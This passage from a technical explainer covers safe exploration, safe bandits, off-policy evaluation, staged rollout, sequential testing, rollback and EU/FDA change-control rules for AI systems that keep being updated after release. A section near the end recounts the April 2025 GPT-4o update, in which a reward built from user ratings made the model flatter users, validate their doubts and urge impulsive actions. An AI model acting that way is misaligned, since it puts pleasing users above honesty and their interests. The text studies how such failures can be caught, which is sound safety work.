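The assistant's month of data supports the first assumption, except where faults went unreported. Ordinary sampling noise satisfies the second, but coordinated fake reports violate it. The third is doubtful for any product whose users change their habits, and the fourth is the hardest to check.

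A kernel defines a family of functions made by adding up bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, k(z_i, x)$, where $z_i$ is the centre of a bump and $w_i$ its weight. The norm of such a function is

$$\|f\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, k(z_i, z_j)} .$$

Its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm. A single bump of height $v$ has a norm of 1. Taller functions have larger norms, and so do functions that change quickly relative to the length scale.

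The norm determines how many standard deviations the bounds must span. If measurements are exact, the prediction can be wrong by up to $\|f\|\,\sigma(x)$, where $f$ is the difference between the true curve and the operator's initial guess. Noise adds a further term. Bounds of two standard deviations are therefore too narrow for some curves with $\|f\| = 3$. One of these passes through 1.2% at a threshold of 0.30 and reaches $1.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 2.1\%$ at 0.25, a threshold that SafeOpt has just admitted as safe.

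If thresholds come in steps of 0.01, the lowest one that the operator may try first depends on the factor:

| Factor $\beta$ | Lowest threshold admitted |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

If the Gaussian process accurately described the operator's uncertainty, the chance of a fault share above 2% at 0.25 would be only about 0.6%. This probability assumes that the true curve is a random draw from the model, whereas the norm-based guarantee covers every curve whose norm is below the limit.

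### The dispute over the confidence bounds

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, raise two objections to SafeOpt. The first is that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretical formula for $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant factor of 2, and so lost the safety guarantee. One such formula has very large constants, and a better one is hard to calculate. In their simulations, using a rule of thumb led to significant errors in the bounds even on fairly easy problems.

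Their second objection applies even to a correct implementation. The algorithm needs a limit on the norm to calculate its bounds, but no one currently knows how to derive that limit from what an engineer may know, such as how fast a motor can turn or how much a sensor can err. The norm depends on the whole curve, including the parts that nobody has measured. In simulations, a limit that was too low caused significant safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that methods like SafeOpt can't ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on the norm.

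Each problem has its own proposed remedy. *Real-β-SafeOpt* uses a newer formula for $\beta$ that is easy to calculate and gives bounds only slightly wider than the usual rules of thumb. It restores the guarantee, but the operator still has to know the norm.

*Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization* (LoSBO) drops the norm. It needs a limit $L$ on how fast the harm can change per unit of the parameter, and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. For a harm that must stay below $\tau$, it admits a setting $x$ if some earlier measurement $y_s$ at $x_s$ satisfies

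$$y_s + E + L\,|x - x_s| \le \tau .$$

This resembles the safe distance used with the log barrier. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which admitted setting to try, but not to determine which settings are safe, so a poor $\beta$ can only make the search less efficient. The longer paper on this work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), proves that if $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

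For the assistant, an error limit of 0.1 points would be about five times the standard error of a month's fault share. If the share changes by at most 10 points per unit of threshold, LoSBO admits thresholds down to 0.23. With the more cautious figure of 30 points per unit, it admits them only down to 0.28. But a share estimated from random sessions has no useful hard limit on its error, so safety is again highly probable rather than certain.

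The rate of change is easier to interpret than the norm, but the operator may not know it either. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating it from a simulation or by testing how sensitive the system is to small changes. Simulation is difficult when the system includes people, and sensitivity tests require trials near the settings in question.

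### Irregular noise and unknown norms

Later work relaxes some of SafeOpt's other assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) handles noise that often takes extreme values or varies between settings. The operator supplies a noise model, and before each trial the algorithm draws many simulated errors from it and uses the largest as its error limit. At the accuracy used in the paper, one measured quantity requires 71 draws for the first trial and 171 for the two-hundredth.

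In one of their tests, the noise had frequent extreme values and grew with the parameter. The standard method made an unsafe trial, while theirs made none. But they had set the standard method's noise scale to 0.00001, which was thousands of times too small over most of the parameter's range, so the test mainly shows how much harm a badly wrong noise estimate can do. Their method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm in 200 trials without a safety violation. The method still requires a known norm, which they set to 1 in every experiment, so the second objection still applies.

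*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) addresses that objection by estimating the norm from samples of the function. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues avoid using the norm. They generate many random curves, adjust each to fit the measurements after allowing for noise, and use the highest and lowest values at each setting as bounds. In an example with 1,000 settings, a standard formula required 21,338 curves. Counting how many curves touched the bounds reduced the requirement to 674.

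On a real Furuta pendulum, which is kept upright by moving a rotating arm, the method tuned two parameters in 20 trials without breaking the limits on either angle, and the pendulum swung much less afterwards. The guarantee is weaker than this result because it applies to each trial separately and the settings allowed a 10% chance of failure, so two unsafe trials out of 20 would have been consistent with it. It also assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random curves. If an operator's simulated fault curves all rose smoothly, the guarantee would not protect against a sudden jump.

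### Many parameters

SafeOpt checks every setting on a grid. Two parameters with 101 values each give 10,201 settings, while ten parameters with only ten values each would give ten billion. Fiedler and colleagues' LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, replaces the grid with local searches from random starting points, which makes problems with a moderate number of parameters practical.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents HDSafeBO, an algorithm for tuning hundreds or thousands of parameters. HDSafeBO compresses the parameters into a smaller space that preserves the distances between settings. It then searches a small region around the best safe setting found so far, enlarging the region after successes and shrinking it after failures.

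HDSafeBO also uses a much weaker test of safety than SafeOpt when the operator requires a safety probability below 50%. It can then admit a setting if the favourable end of the margin meets the limit, whereas SafeOpt requires the unfavourable end to do so. With a requirement of 30%, for example, HDSafeBO would admit a threshold with a predicted fault share of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although the chance that its true share is below 2% is only 37%. If the operator requires more than 50%, HDSafeBO uses the unfavourable end.

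On artificial problems with 1,000 parameters, SafeOpt could not expand its safe set. HDSafeBO found better settings than five other methods, and a higher share of its trials were safe. It also learned to control a simulated arm by adjusting 55 muscles, which the alternatives failed to do. Its kind of guarantee may suit tasks in which a failed trial does little damage, but not tasks that must limit faulty code in customers' products.

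### Borrowing data from similar systems

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a study from Ericsson, tunes the tilt or beam width of a mobile-phone antenna, where one trial can take up to a day. The method finds the antenna with the most similar past behaviour and adds ten of its data points to the model of the antenna being tuned, to help the search get past unsafe settings that would otherwise block it.

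In simulations, the borrowed data made the early search more efficient. In one example, it created three separate safe regions, so the search could start in places it might not otherwise have reached. But those regions are safe only if the two antennas behave alike. The assistant's operator would take the same risk by using fault reports from Python programmers to decide which thresholds are safe for C programmers.

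### Results on real equipment

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on physical equipment. Of these, 57 used the basic method without safety limits or other extensions, and 16 used safe exploration, on machines such as quadrotor drones, rotating drives and walking robots. Most of the 110 tuned fewer than ten parameters.

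The review confirms that most applications depart from the theory by setting $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3. This often invalidates the guarantee, though Stenger and colleagues add that the resulting behaviour may still be usefully cautious. Safety also depends heavily on the kernel's settings, and a team tuning a self-driving race car reported violations because these were wrong. Many studies fix the length scale and similar quantities beforehand, but it isn't always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

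These machines are easier to tune safely than a product with users. A trial on a pendulum may take seconds, and the engineer sees at once whether it broke a limit. The assistant's operator waits about three days for most of the fault reports, so 20 one-day trials would take almost three months if each had to wait for the previous trial's reports. Programmers' habits could change in that time, and only two of the 110 studies tuned equipment whose behaviour was changing. The 110 studies suggest that SafeOpt can handle a few thresholds or similar settings, but they offer no evidence about tuning the weights of a large model. In the early test closest to a live AI system, Sui and colleagues tried the original algorithm on movie recommendations. They also tried it on spinal cord stimulation.

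### Linear models with a limit in every round

*Safe linear bandits* make a stronger assumption about the shape of the functions, and can learn faster if it is right. They describe each action by a list $a$ of $d$ features, and assume that its expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of those features. The system estimates the cost weights $\hat\mu$ from past results and admits an action only if

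$$a^\top \hat\mu + \beta \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a} \;\le\; \tau, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_s a_s a_s^\top ,$$

where the sum covers past actions and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The square root is large for actions whose features have rarely appeared before. Among the admitted actions, the system picks the one with the highest plausible reward, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

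The system learns from each result about every action that shares features with the one it tried. The safe set can therefore grow to include actions far from any the system has tried, without expanding in small steps. If the cost isn't a weighted sum of the features, the predictions for those distant actions may be badly wrong.

Early on, the bounds may be too wide to admit anything new. Some methods then mix a new action with the safe one. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) applies the limit to the expected result of a whole policy, which may choose its actions at random. If the safe action has cost $c_0$ and the new one costs at most 1, the system can choose the new one with probability

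$$p = \frac{\tau - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

and keep the expected cost within $\tau$. For the assistant, $p$ is $0.008/0.988$, or about 0.8%, which allows 81 sessions a day even if every one of them ended in a fault. The programmers in those sessions would have no protection, though, because the limit covers only the average over the system's random choices. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* uses mixtures of this kind as well.

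A narrow safety margin slows learning, and no algorithm can fully avoid this slowdown. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves that for bandits with a hard limit in every round, the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds must grow at least as fast as $(\Delta/\rho)\sqrt T$, where $\Delta$ is how much worse the safe strategy is than the best permitted one, and $\rho$ is the safe strategy's safety margin. The assistant could gain one percentage point and has a margin of 0.8 points, so $\Delta/\rho$ is 1.25. If its fault share had started at 1.9%, the margin would be 0.1 points and the ratio would be 10.

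A per-round limit can also protect reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's reward in that round. With $\alpha = 0.01$, every threshold the assistant serves would need a kept share of at least 59.4%, which rules out thresholds above 0.33.

### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

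All of these methods limit an expected cost, whereas Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the probability that the realised cost exceeds $\tau$. In their model, a person in situation $X$ receives an action $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, such as a dose, and the cost is

$$C = g(\alpha)\,\big(c(X) + \xi\big) .$$

Here $c(X)$ is the mean cost of a full dose, $\xi$ is noise, and $g$ is a known response curve that rises from 0 to 1.

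They assume that the noise exceeds any level $z$ with a probability of at most $e^{-z^2/2\kappa^2}$, where $\kappa$ is its scale. Setting this probability equal to the permitted risk $\delta$ gives $z = \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$. The realised cost therefore stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$g(\alpha)\left(c(X) + \kappa\sqrt{2 \ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau .$$

Suppose the limit is 1, the mean cost is 0.5, the noise scale is 0.2 and $g(\alpha) = \alpha$. With a permitted risk of 5%, the bracket is $0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99$, so the full action is allowed. Lowering the permitted risk to 1% raises the bracket to $0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11$, so only about 90% of the full action is allowed. A limit on expected cost would allow the full action even at a mean cost of 1, where symmetric noise would put half of the outcomes over the limit.

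The rule is conservative because it covers every noise distribution that satisfies the assumption. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the full action would exceed the limit only about 0.6% of the time, which would meet even the 1% requirement.

The system has to learn the mean cost as it goes. It divides each observed cost by $g(\alpha)$, fits a linear model to the results, and replaces $c(X)$ in the rule with an upper confidence bound. It can begin without any data if the largest possible mean cost is known. If that maximum were 1 in the example, the first action under a 1% risk would be $1/(1 + 0.61)$, or 62% of the full action. The permitted action then rises towards 90% as the bound approaches 0.5. For $d$ features, the regret grows as $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. It doesn't increase when the operator demands a lower risk, because regret is measured against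 the best policy under the same restriction.

In simulations, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since the other method was not designed to limit realised costs. They also tested their method on NASA battery data, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. They first fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth, so the test couldn't show what happens when the linear assumption fails. They have not yet tested the method in a clinic.

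The assistant's operator can still limit realised faults, even though the threshold doesn't behave like a dose with a known response curve. To keep the realised fault rate within 2% on 95% of days, the operator lowers the limit on SafeOpt's upper bound to just under 1.8%, as calculated earlier. This rules out a threshold of 0.25 for a whole day's traffic, because its upper bound is 1.9%. The lowest admissible threshold is then 0.26, which has an upper bound of 1.78%.

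## Testing, releasing and rolling back an update

The limits on trials and updates rest on a model, a confidence bound or an assumed rate of change, and any of these may be wrong. An operator should therefore test each new version, called the *candidate*, before it replaces the old one. The cheapest order is to begin with checks that expose no users:

| Check | Users exposed to the candidate | What it can miss |
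|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | None | Anything that no test covers |
| Estimate from logged data | None | Outputs absent from the logs, and changes in users' habits |
| Trial on a small share of traffic | A few percent | Rare faults and slow harms |
| Wider release in stages | A growing share | Harms that no tracked measure shows |
| Continued monitoring, with rollback if needed | Everyone | The same, and harm done before the alarm |

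A fixed suite is a set of recorded tasks with known good answers. For the coding assistant's threshold, the operator can replay old requests to count how many suggestions a candidate would show, but not to learn which ones programmers would keep. For a large model, a suite can test whether the code works, but small drops are still hard to detect. Suppose the old version passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the candidate passes 790. If the two versions get different results on 40 tasks, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six, so a gap of ten is weak evidence that the candidate is worse.

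### Estimating a candidate from logged data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses logs from an older version to estimate how well a candidate would do. It reweights the logged outcomes by importance ratios, as is also done when training on older data. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gave these estimates a lower confidence bound. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) turned that bound into a release rule.

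Let $X_i$ be the reward of logged interaction $i$, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its importance ratio. A few enormous ratios could dominate the average, so the method replaces any $X_i$ above a cap $c$ with $c$. If $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the capped values, the candidate's true average reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than

$$\bar Y - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

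Capping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. Raising the cap discards less reward but makes the last term larger. The method sets the cap $c$ using a twentieth of the data and calculates the bound on the rest.

The assistant's operator can use this method to evaluate thresholds that nobody has served. Suppose the logs contain 10,000 sessions, randomly divided between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35, with at most one suggestion per session, and the candidate threshold is 0.27. If a session's suggestion scored below 0.25 or above 0.35, all three thresholds lead to the same action and the ratio is 1. For scores in between, the logged action had a probability of one half, so the ratio is 2 if the candidate would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. The estimate averages 60.6%, but the bound is about 1.5 percentage points lower, at 59.1%, which is below the baseline's 60%.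 The candidate is better than the baseline, but the operator would need about 57,000 sessions for an even chance of proving it.

If the logs lack actions that the candidate would take, the estimate is too low. An underestimate is cautious for the kept share but dangerous for the fault share. Suppose the operator has logs only from a threshold of 0.30 and wants to evaluate 0.25. The 5% of sessions with a suggestion scored between the two would add no faults to the estimate, so 0.25 would look as safe as 0.30. The operator can instead estimate the share of sessions *without* a fault. The missing 5% then count as faults, so the candidate's fault share could be as high as 6.2% and it fails the 2% limit.

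Testing many candidates on the same data gives bad ones more chances to pass by luck. To address this, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to search for a single promising candidate and the rest to test it once. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance falls below the required level, the procedure returns "no solution found" and the old version stays in use.

They tested this on two simulated control problems and on a simulation of targeted advertising built from a large company's data. In the advertising problem and one of the control problems, no trial approved a bad version. In the other control problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the error rate was below 0.6%, against a permitted 5%. The procedure needed about 900 recorded attempts to improve the policy in the car problem, or 400 with a more careful search. Approximate bounds based on resampling the data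 needed as few as 50, but their error rate can exceed the stated limit.

All of these guarantees assume that future users will behave like past ones. For long outputs, the importance ratios also vary so much that the bound is too low to be useful. The method therefore works better for tuning a threshold or choosing among a few actions than for updating a language model that writes hundreds of tokens.

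### A trial on a small share of traffic

A small trial limits the damage from a very bad candidate. Suppose a candidate's true fault share is 6% and 5% of the assistant's sessions in a day, or 500, use it. About 30 of them will have a fault, compared with 600 if every session had used the candidate. Programmers will have reported about 11 of the 30 by the end of the day. The operator would expect about two reports at the old rate of 1.2%, so it can withdraw this candidate within a day.

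Confirming that a good candidate is safe takes much longer. If the true fault share is 1.5%, the operator needs about 6,000 sessions for a 90% chance of showing, with 95% one-sided confidence, that it is below 2%. The formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 1.282\sqrt{0.015 \times 0.985}}{0.02 - 0.015}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}000 .$$

The multiplier 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 1.282 from the 90% chance of success. At 5% of traffic, the trial takes 12 days, plus about three more for late fault reports. The operator can shorten the trial by giving it more traffic once early results rule out a disaster. For example, three days at 5% and two at 25% provide 6,500 sessions.

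Changing the candidate's share of traffic during a trial can distort comparisons with the old version. Suppose both versions have a kept share of 60% on weekdays and 63% at the weekend, and the candidate gets 5% of traffic on weekdays and 50% at the weekend. Over the week, the candidate's pooled kept share is 62.4% and the old version's is 60.5%, although the two are equally good. The operator should compare the versions within each day and then average the differences.

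### Why repeated looks mislead

The 6,000-session calculation assumes that operators check the results only once, at the end. They usually check during the trial as well, and an ordinary 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error at each check. Because the estimate fluctuates as data arrives, an operator who stops at the first significant result is likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the difference. If two versions don't really differ, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false finding eventually becomes certain.

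Clinical trials avoid this by scheduling each look at the data in advance and using a stricter test each time. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes such restrictions as typically infeasible in online experiments.

A test that allows any number of looks can be built from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the candidate's fault share is below 2%. Each faulty session multiplies the money by $0.015/0.02 = 0.75$, and each fault-free session by $0.985/0.98 \approx 1.005$. If the true share is exactly 2%, the average factor is

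$$0.02 \times \frac{0.015}{0.02} + 0.98 \times \frac{0.985}{0.98} = 1 ,$$

so the bet is fair. If the share is higher, the gambler loses on average. Now suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. The average holding can't exceed the original $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The operator can therefore check the balance after every session and approve the candidate whenever it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of approving one that breaks the limit.

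At a true fault share of 1.5%, this takes about 4,300 sessions on average, fewer than the fixed test's 6,000. But the number varies, and reaching a 90% chance of success takes about 8,400. The operator should count only sessions old enough for most reports to be in. After three days, programmers have reported about 95% of faults, so the bet should use a limit of 1.9% instead of 2%.

A *confidence sequence* makes the same kind of bet against every possible value and keeps the values against which the gambler has not yet reached $1/\alpha$ dollars, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. The resulting intervals satisfy

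$$P(\theta \in \mathrm{CI}_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value and $\mathrm{CI}_t$ the interval after $t$ observations. An ordinary interval guarantees this only for one $t$ chosen in advance.

For outcomes between 0 and 1, a formula by Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, gives the interval

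$$\bar X_t \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}} .$$

After a day of the assistant's traffic, this interval extends about 2.1 percentage points either way, compared with one point for the ordinary interval and about four for the bound from *Conservative Bandits*. Howard and colleagues recommend other versions for practical use, one of which stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval across a very large range of sample sizes. Even with that version, matching the ordinary interval's precision can take up to nearly four times as much data.

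With a confidence sequence, the operator may stop the test for any reason or keep collecting data after an unclear result. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) suggests ending an experiment when the interval for the difference between the old and new versions excludes zero, or when it is so narrow around zero that any difference is too small to matter.

### Errors across many releases

Confidence sequences correct for checking one candidate's results many times, but each new candidate brings another chance of error. An operator testing one candidate every five hours, the pace Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer, would test about 1,750 a year. If all of them were slightly harmful and each had a 5% chance of wrongly passing its test, about 88 would reach users. If each of those lowered the kept share by 0.1 points and the losses added up, the assistant's kept share would fall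 from 60% to about 51%.

A test on that scale cannot detect a single loss of 0.1 points, but ten such losses would add up to a full point. The operator can catch this decline by comparing every release with an old, fully tested version that a small group of users keeps using. The same comparison can catch gradual drift in a model's outputs.

Making each test stricter also helps. Over $k$ tests with error rate $\delta$, the chance of approving at least one bad version is at most $\min(1, k\delta)$. Thomas and colleagues originally gave this bound as $2\delta$, which Thomas (2017) corrected in an erratum. Keeping the yearly chance to 5% with 1,750 candidates requires an error rate of only about 0.003% per test, which raises the sessions needed for each test from 6,000 to about 21,000. The assistant's 3.65 million sessions a year would cover only about 170 such tests, even if every session belonged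 to a trial.

With one candidate a week, each test needs about 14,000 sessions, or a fifth of the week's traffic, to give the same yearly protection. The assistant's operator therefore has to either release updates less often than Cursor does or accept that the tests will miss small harms.

### Monitoring and rollback

An update that passes its trial still needs monitoring, since rare faults may appear only at full scale. The same betting method can serve as an alarm if the gambler now bets that the fault share is *above* 2%, multiplying the money by $0.03/0.02 = 1.5$ after a faulty session and by $0.97/0.98 \approx 0.99$ after a fault-free one. If the true share rose to 4%, the balance would reach $20 after about 470 sessions on average. If the share stayed at or below 2%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm would be at most 5%. Missing reports can delay this alarm but can't cause a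 false one, so it can run on incomplete data.

The alarm should restart regularly, because after months of good results the balance would be close to zero, and a sudden rise in faults would take a long time to bring it back up. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, but a false alarm does little harm if returning to the old version is quick.

A *rollback* returns the live system to an earlier version, so the operator has to keep that version ready to serve. It helps to decide beforehand which results will trigger a rollback and who may order it, because a team that has worked on a release has reasons to explain away bad results. Automatic tuning should stop at the same time, or the same reward may lead the system back to the behavior that prompted the rollback.

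Late reports can make a successful rollback look like a failure. Suppose a candidate with a fault share of 2.4% serves everyone for three days before the operator restores the old version. About 230 of the candidate's faults are still unreported at that point. The next day, programmers file about 190 fault reports, compared with the usual 120, but only about 44 concern the restored version. The operator can see this by sorting the reports by the version that produced the code. A rollback doesn't repair faulty code already in customers' projects, so the operator may need to warn the people who accepted it.

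### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A harmful update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed most of these checks. OpenAI gave a detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy* is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

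OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

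Changes that look harmless separately can do this when their effects add up. Suppose the primary reward penalises a flattering answer by 3 points, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points in its favour. The answer's net score is −1.8 with any one change, −0.6 with any two and +0.6 with all three, at which point training starts to encourage flattery.

The candidate then went through OpenAI's usual review:

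- **Offline evaluations** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a release, but concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy in its release process.
- **Expert testers** who spent time talking to the model did not specifically report sycophancy. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.
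- **A small A/B test** suggested that users liked the new model.

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' doubts. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. The company watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

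In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. The longer account promised changes to the release process:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
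- The process will include tests for sycophancy, and the results of hands-on testing will count for more.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

### Which checks could have caught it

The most obvious test is a fixed test for sycophancy. OpenAI could, for example, have asked the model each question twice, once with the user expressing a wrong opinion, and counted how often the answer changed to match that opinion. It would have needed to run the test on the candidate that combined all the changes, since each change might have passed by itself.

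The testers' doubts were the only warning OpenAI reports having before release. They were vague, but they came from people other than those who gave the thumbs ratings. The A/B test lacked that independence because it measured thumbs ratings, along with preferences between answers and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. An estimate from logged thumbs ratings would have had the same flaw. More users or a stricter confidence bound would have made the misleading A/B result more precise.

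A longer trial might have helped if users grew tired of the flattery, as OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests. It is less clear that a slower release would have helped. OpenAI missed the problem in the small test, then recognised it within two days of releasing the update to everyone. A release to a few percent of users might not have produced enough complaints to change the company's mind, though far fewer people would have received the update in the meantime. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 1% would have been five million people.

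This account comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake. It published no figures for the A/B test or for how much more sycophantic the model became, and it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

In some industries, a regulator has to approve a product before sale, and a significant change can require a new approval. That would make frequent tuning impossible, so regulators in the United States and the European Union let companies get some changes assessed in advance.

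The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through *predetermined change control plans*. Its current final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and follows an earlier final version of December 2024. A plan should have three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
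3. an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality controls.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit or medical devices. These must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", but changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Under Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the first assessment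 must also have covered the changes.

Article 15 requires developers to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the data a system later learns from. Recital 155 describes monitoring after release as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them but didn't change the exemption for planned changes. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the obligations now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that keeps tuning an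 older system therefore has to watch for when its updates add up to such a change.

That point is hard to identify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy research centre CERRE, discusses a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. Either change could affect how the system treats different groups, but it is unclear whether either counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

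CERRE also describes a chain of hospital systems in which a planned update makes one system's risk scores more accurate. A second system sets its alarm thresholds using those scores, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Testing each system separately would not reveal this problem.

The legal status of live trials is also uncertain. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, although their developers routinely send some users' requests to unreleased versions.

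An operator could describe the tuning of a single threshold precisely enough for either regime. The plan might allow thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40 and changes of at most 0.01 a day, require the upper confidence bound on the fault share to be below 2%, and specify when to roll back. The effects of updating all the weights of a large model every few hours are much harder to describe in advance. The provider can specify the training method, the tests and the permitted range of results, but can't list the behaviors that training may produce.
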